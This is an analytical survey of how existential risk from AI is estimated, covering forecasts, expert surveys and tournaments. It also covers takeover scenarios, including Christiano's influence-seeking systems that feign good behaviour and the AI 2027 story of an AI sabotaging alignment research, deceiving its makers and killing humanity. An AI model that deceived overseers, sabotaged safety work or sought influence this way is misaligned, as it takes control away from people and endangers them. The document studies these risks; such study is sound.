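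Different values could also lead two people who agree on every probability to make opposite choices between the earlier projects. If the mediocre future is a stable, low-technology society and someone rates it at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the gain is about 0.046 from preventing extinction but only 0.005 from improving survival.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have shifted their attention away from extinction over the past few years and now give much more priority to other risks from AI. Hutchinson suggests that better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress and worries about American government may explain the shift, but also finds sociological explanations plausible and is unsure how much anyone should read into it.

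## How are probabilities put on these outcomes, and how reliable are they?

Choosing between preventing extinction and improving survival requires a probability for each outcome. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from last year's fires, but there are no known cases of a civilization building a superintelligence from which to estimate the risk of extinction.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, represents danger with a clock instead of a probability. Beard and Torres describe how its editors set the Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, with midnight standing for global destruction. The editors moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and back to 17 minutes in 1991. The clock shows whether its keepers think the danger is growing, but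 a minute on it has no fixed meaning, so nobody can use a setting in a calculation or check whether it was right.

Existential-risk researchers mostly use subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something when no frequency data exist. If you give an event a 10 per cent chance, you should be equally willing to stake a prize on the event or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Your numbers also have to be consistent. An event can't be less likely than a special case of it, and the probabilities of outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping must add up to 100 per cent. But consistent probabilities can still differ widely, since one person can give extinction a 1 per cent chance and another 90 per cent without either breaking these rules.

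A good forecaster is also calibrated, which means about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results. People could check Good's date of 1978 for machine intelligence by waiting, but human extinction can happen only once, so there can be no series of results to check its probability against.

### Individual judgements

The simplest method is for one well-informed person to consider the evidence and estimate a probability. In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out, an estimate Joy cited. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that present civilisation had no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of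 one caused by AI whose aims conflict with ours at one in ten.

People who build AI have since added their own figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman records an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports an estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which he called "ridiculously high".

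| Person | Year | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
| Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | Until 2100 | 50% or more |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not given | 20% |
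| Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not given | 10–25% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Not given | At least 10% |

These figures are much less comparable than they look because they cover different periods and outcomes. Leslie's 30 per cent is for five centuries, which at a constant risk is about 7 per cent a century, below Ord's one in six. Rees's figure is the highest, but it is for the collapse of civilisation, which plenty of people could survive. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers a decade, while Ord's 10 per cent for AI covers a century. If Ord's risk were the same in every decade, it would be about 1 per cent a decade, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's.

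Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the risk from AI between about 3 and 30 per cent. The list is also a biased sample of opinion, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom publish an estimate.

### Multiplying premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to show the reasoning behind such a number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He broke the argument that they would cause a catastrophe before 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

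| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
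| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 per cent. His method lets a critic change one number and see how the total changes. For example, somebody who is certain that people will be able to build the machines can replace 65 with 100 per cent, but this raises the total only to about 8 per cent because most of the doubt is about what happens after that point.

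The result is sensitive to small changes made together. Adding 10 percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to just under 2 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether they think something is 40 or 50 per cent likely. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, at least twice what he had published a year earlier.

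Critics object that long chains of premises push the final probability down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his favourite example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was about 2 per cent. Trump's win doesn't refute the forecast, since 2 per cent events sometimes happen, but the reasoning is flawed. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than one half.

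The same could be true of Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems had already done over a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, people would have learned that their safeguards were worse than they thought. The chance of complete failure would then be higher than it seems now. Carlsmith did ask for probabilities that take the earlier premises as given, but it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the first four have come true. People are also reluctant to say 98 per cent when they could say 90. Over ten premises, 98 per cent each gives a product of 82 per cent, while 90 per cent each gives 35 per cent. A chain of premises also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out people deliberately using AI to kill, for instance.

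But people who refuse to divide a prediction into steps make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although its scenario is a special case of the first. A vivid account of how AI kills everyone could easily seem too likely for the same reason, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a good way to correct for this.

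The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into separate conditions. Someone who lists six safeguards that must all work for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80 per cent chance, will put the chance of survival at only 26 per cent. The objection applies to the five premises of the two-outcome view too. Multiplying them at 90 per cent each gave 59 per cent, which may be too low if a single fact, such as very fast self-improvement, would make several of them true at once.

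### Asking many experts

Researchers can also survey many people and report the spread of their answers. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is an opinion about policy, and people with very different estimates of the risk could share it.

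The newest large study of probabilities dates from late 2025 and is reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than some hurricanes have cost. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, at least one such catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely. The risks overlap a good deal, so the real figure is probably lower. These figures are of little use for estimating the chance of extinction.

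Earlier surveys asked about extinction directly. In July 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out before 2100 was 19 per cent. The median was 5 per cent for extinction by superintelligent AI and also 5 per cent for extinction by nanotechnological weapons. The questionnaire also asked about disasters that would kill at least a billion people. For nuclear war, the median estimate was 10 per cent for such a disaster and 1 per cent for extinction, while for AI both were 5 per cent. The participants seem to have thought that if a superintelligence killed a billion people, it would go on to kill everyone, which is close to the two-outcome view.

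Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as people. On average, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of about one in three, including 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe. But the answers varied widely between groups. Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe 24 per cent, while a group of the most cited AI researchers gave it 8 per cent.

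The research group AI Impacts used nearly the same five outcomes in a much bigger survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers that October. It asked about the effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, gives these answers from 2,704 people:

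| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, people flourish far more than now) | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

On average, these researchers gave a combined 32 per cent to the two extremes and 68 per cent to everything in between. Very few people who hold the two-outcome view could have answered this way. But the labels are vague. People might flourish far more than now and still fall well short of transcendence. Some researchers may also have counted a permanent dictatorship as more bad than good, while others counted it as extremely bad.

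### Who answers, and what do they think the question means?

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15 per cent took part. Their answers alone prove very little about the views of everyone invited. If half of the respondents gave extinction a probability of at least 5 per cent, the share of all those invited who would have done so could still be below 8 per cent.

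AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The organisers paid respondents, and 95 per cent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. More tellingly, people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power as everyone else, 5 per cent. They are unlikely to have joined the survey because they feared AI. But since the median was the same however much respondents had thought about the subject, the estimates may not reflect much thought.

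Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5 per cent for future AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These answers repeat the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, because losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome and so can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way.

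The same survey produced an even stranger gap when it asked about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the estimate in a similar survey a year before.

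The estimate also depends on which average is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the general question had a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Researchers put an adapted version to the audience before a Harvard event on AI risk, and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend such an event tend to be worried about AI risk already, but the slightly different wording and the great improvement in AI since 2023 may also explain some of the difference.

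Some social scientists would rather not ask for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions hide the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

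That finding is compatible with the AI Impacts results. You can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. The sample is also weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6 per cent response rate, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 per cent.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports language models' answers to the general AI Impacts question, asked word for word. These answers are not independent evidence, because the models are trained on text that discusses these surveys.

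### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people argue out disagreements like these in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that 89 of them were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other relevant subjects, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

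Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams over several stages. The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy. They could not pay anyone for being right about extinction, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
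| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any cause kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

Both groups thought that an AI disaster would probably leave survivors. The experts considered the smaller catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, whereas the respondents at Oxford in 2008 had rated a billion deaths and extinction equally likely. The people and thresholds differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a general move towards graded outcomes.

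The experts' estimate for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate did almost nothing to narrow the gap. The institute later ran a smaller study, in which participants who were concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two sides looked together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and ought to change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point. It seems that the two sides disagreed mostly about how the world works over long periods, and that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would settle this.

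By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

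On each of the four tests, the experts gave the true result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the tests are only slightly stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than a single test would be, because one burst of progress in language models lay behind all four results. If the tests had been independent, we could have multiplied the ratios, and the evidence would have favoured the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

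The experts also expected fast progress where it didn't happen. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They may simply expect more from new technology, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

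### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

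Todd took part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect repeated predictions from the same people. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more than most of the panel expected, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for an achievement of that kind was about 2054.

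Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated AI's ability at hacking tasks by 20 percentage points. They were forecasting about a year ahead, on trends that were already visible. Even over such periods, people are too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer. Many chose ranges so narrow that, on one question, no outcome could have made more than half of them right.

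LEAP has also asked its members about the general pace of AI progress. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28 per cent to a slow one. These figures should be treated with caution, because a reader who checked the full report argued that the announcement had seriously misdescribed the experts' answers.

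### From test scores to extinction

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI depends on how likely people are to build extremely capable machines and how likely those machines are to kill everyone. Test scores are mainly evidence about the first. AI has progressed faster than the sceptics expected, but that is not enough to show that the people who were most worried about it were right.

In the tournament, superforecasters already gave artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, about a 75 per cent chance of existing by 2100. Dividing their 0.38 per cent for extinction by this figure gives about a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction if such machines exist. This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions. If superforecasters learned that the machines were certain to arrive, their estimate for extinction would rise from 0.38 to 0.5 per cent,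 still only a sixth of the experts' estimate. Being wrong about mathematics olympiads therefore gives them little reason to raise their extinction estimate, unless it also changes their view of what the machines would do.

Faster progress might change that view somewhat, because it leaves less time for safety research. Someone who expected fifty years of preparation has a reason to worry more if there are only five. But Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People can be wrong about what machines are able to do and still be right about the consequences.

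The tournament also provides a direct test of whether skill at short-range prediction carries over to long-range risks. If it did, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards one side, but the correlation between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero. The same doubt applies to machine forecasters. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still have to find out how this success fades as the questions become less ordinary.

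Waiting will not help much to show which group's forecast was better either. The experts gave a 97 per cent probability that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.62 per cent. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability could be justified by a record of similar events, which insurers have, or by a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, since they can count craters and calculate orbits. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feelings expressed as numbers. They argue that governments shouldn't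 restrict people's freedom on this basis, and should prefer measures that make sense under a wide range of estimates.

AI Impacts accepts that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts, but argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes down a figure. The guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guess of the official who decides.

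If a safety measure costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Suppose the damage would be $100 trillion, which is less than a year of the world's output, excluding any value for the lives lost. The measure is then worth its cost if the risk is above 1 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, so it is still relying on a probability, though only as an upper limit and not as a specific estimate.

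The tournament's experts, who put the risk at 3 per cent, would approve the measure, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38 per cent, would reject it. Here Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case, because the decision depends on a disagreement that nobody knows how to resolve. But if the measure cost $1 billion, it would be worth having at any risk above 0.01 per cent, and both groups would approve it. Even very unreliable estimates can be good enough to justify a cheap precaution, provided it would remove a tenth of the risk. That is another subjective probability, and researchers have surveyed it much less.

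## What do scenarios of AI development add to a list of outcomes?

A scenario describes a sequence of events that leads to an outcome. A government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure needs to know how each outcome might come about and where somebody could change the course of events, as well as how probable each outcome is. Some scenarios are intended as predictions, while others are meant only to examine causes and find the points at which people make decisions.

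### Twelve destinations without directions

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, sums up each in a sentence or two. They fall into four groups:

| Superintelligence? | Do humans survive? | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, gatekeeper, protector god, enslaved god, zookeeper |
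| Yes | No | Conquerors, descendants |
| No | Yes | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion |
| No | No | Self-destruction |

Many of these outcomes are neither extinction nor transcendence. The gatekeeper is a superintelligence that exists only to prevent anyone from building another, so technology stops advancing forever. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, who lament their fate. The protector god makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists. The conquerors and the descendants both replace humanity, but people regard the descendants as worthy children, much as Moravec did.

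Humans die out in three of the twelve futures, but that fraction isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction. It would have changed if Tegmark had split the enslaved god, whose human owners may use it for good or ill, into two futures. The list is better suited to asking what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* asks readers which future they prefer, and describes the futures as things that might happen over "the coming millennia". But someone who hopes for a protector god and fears a zookeeper can't learn from the list which decisions lead to either. The difference might depend on a detail of the goals engineers give the machine.

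### Losing control without a takeover

The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more interested in how an outcome could come about. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he doubted the familiar story in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He described two slower processes that could both take place while companies and governments were using AI for almost everything.

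One scenario begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Police can more easily count reported crimes than the crimes they prevent, and a company can more easily tell whether an advertisement persuaded someone than whether it helped them learn the truth. Machine learning improves a program by trial and error, which works best when people can quickly measure success. As AI improves, society therefore gets much better at reaching the easily measured goals and falls behind on the others. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may eventually have fewer complaints because the AI suppresses them.

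People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But Christiano expected society to become too complicated for humans to correct without more AI, which they would also have to train on something measurable. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over events, even while many people got richer. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

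In the other process, training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, since good results bring it more trust and more work. Testing whether systems seem nice would favour those that are best at seeming nice. These systems would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain influence. It would stop being the best way once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a cyberattack might then start a chain of failures that leaves humans with no control. Engineers who are good at fixing small failures could make this worse, because there would be no medium-sized failures to warn people.

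The main objection to Christiano's account is that it has few concrete details. He had a fair reason to leave them out, since he wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is "highly unlikely", but without them almost nothing that happens in a given year could prove him wrong. Companies already pursue profit at the public's expense, and courts, journalists and voters partly correct them. Christiano's account requires those corrections to fall permanently behind, and he gave a plausible reason why they might but didn't show that they will.

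In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and usually thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that failing to align AI, that is, to give it the aims people intend, makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. Either a 10 per cent chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a tenth would fit that guess.

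### Small harms and a large collapse

In Christiano's scenario, machines gain influence until people cannot take it back. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a route to catastrophe in which no machine needs to seek power. Smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, and distinguishes it from decisive risk, the usual picture, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation.

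Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too overwhelmed by crises at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

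An example with invented numbers shows how harms that kill nobody could greatly raise the risk of collapse. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, and accumulated damage from such harms raises this to 1 per cent. Over thirty years, the chance of collapse rises from 3 to 26 per cent. People would blame the final shock, such as a blackout, but most of the risk would come from the earlier damage.

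The point of no return is the threshold beyond which society cannot absorb the next shock. Nobody knows where it is, and Kasirzadeh leaves the search for warning signs to later research. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and people recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can become global, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse could be permanent.

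The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while accumulative risk calls for many regulators who watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

### What happens when nobody needs people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that societies serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. AI could take over all these roles without any system planning to seize power.

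*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic risk as a chain of events: AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the effort to reduce this risk would have to come late in the chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

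Kulveit and colleagues connected this chain to politics and culture. A state that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI gives it more power to influence what they think. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to die out, but such a culture could flourish once machines did the work. Each loss also makes the others harder to reverse, because people without wages have less political influence to demand a share of the machines' output. The point of no return, which need not fall on a particular day, comes when people have too little influence left in any of the three areas to regain it in the others.

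The strongest objection is that even if most people might lose their power, the owners of the machines and the rulers would keep theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if machines earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. It is hard to see why the leaders of America and China, with honest AI advisers warning them of the danger, would compete until they had lost everything. On this view, gradual disempowerment is usually either a concentration of power or the result of machines with the wrong aims. The paper guesses that a version in which everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either.

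David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the ownership objection in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He argued that competition could still create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly loyal personal AI. Owners who insist on checking every decision will lose business to owners who don't. That explains why people would stop supervising their AIs, but they would still own the profits, so some other mechanism would have to transfer the wealth away from them.

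A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for a simple story to fill this gap, with plausible steps that leave power with the machines instead of shareholders or dictators. The ownership critique includes an attempt. About twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The most profitable systems sometimes pursue aims of their own, and people come to accept this, partly because it justifies what they are already doing. They prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks. People who object use less AI, start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. Each step is imaginable, but the story depends on the machines' aims staying slightly wrong for years.

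That condition may be unstable, because millions of very fast AIs would meanwhile be working on alignment. If they were honest enough to make progress, their successors would be even more honest. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary machine takeover. The critique therefore predicts that alignment will end up either good or bad, which partly restores the two-outcome view. It allows an exception for machines that neither help much nor sabotage anything.

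In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both leave out serious opposition. The feedback loops in their scenarios only make matters worse. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Real societies also have strikes, elections and revolts, which can slow a technology down or change its direction. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect the technological singularity, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. De Garis's war, which people fight before any artilect exists, would be an extreme case. Opposition therefore makes a steady decline less likely, but it doesn't always make the future safer.

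### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more specific than any of these accounts. In 2021 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that forecast a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, so his praise is not independent.

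AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with another of the authors, describes how the team worked. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team made separate forecasts of computing power, security, the machines' goals, the date of superhuman programming and the speed of progress after it. Some of these shaped the story directly. The team listed several hypotheses about the machines' goals, for instance, and used the one they thought most likely. But the forecasts of dates came late, and moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly used them to explain dates they had already chosen. By publication, Kokotajlo's own median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

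In the story, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 because AI helps develop it. In early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has nearly automated programming, and China steals its leading model. AI then improves itself, going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research, and somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders has to vote on whether to continue the race or slow down.

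If the committee votes to race, the AI designs successors that share its goals. Governments give it more and more control, robots build more robots, and America and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint system. Both original AIs secretly have the wrong aims, and so does the joint one. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company changes to a safer design and uses its lead of a few months to make the AI trustworthy. It succeeds, but doesn't have enough time to be sure of that. The point of no return is therefore a single vote in 2027, or at the latest when the machines can survive without people.

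### How the dates have held up

The scenario's authors changed their minds twice in its first year and a half. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved later, to about 2030. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the delay and quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said many people had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

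A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasting company FutureSearch had studied the team's forecasting models before the scenario was published and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, it found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

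In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. They judged the prediction that coding would dominate early 2026 very accurate, and the predicted gap between American and Chinese models about right. In a reply to an outside check by the blog Second Thoughts, they also noted that company revenue had grown faster than predicted.

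The scenario's wrong predictions were mostly about people and institutions. It expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The public paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least on the survey the authors had chosen, and the leading companies' security was weaker. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was helping programmers at the start. The AI Futures Project explains that a METR study suggesting AI was slowing programmers down had not yet come out when they made that estimate.

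The arrival date of the automated coder is still hard to estimate. The forecasters' simplest method starts with the factor by which AI speeds up programming, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses are a factor of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The result then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If the present factor is instead 4, the average estimate in a survey of Anthropic employees, the date is autumn 2027. If it is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

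Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method agreed with two others, one based on revenue and the other on the length of the tasks AI can complete. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the main inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing these numbers, but acknowledge that they may have been biased.

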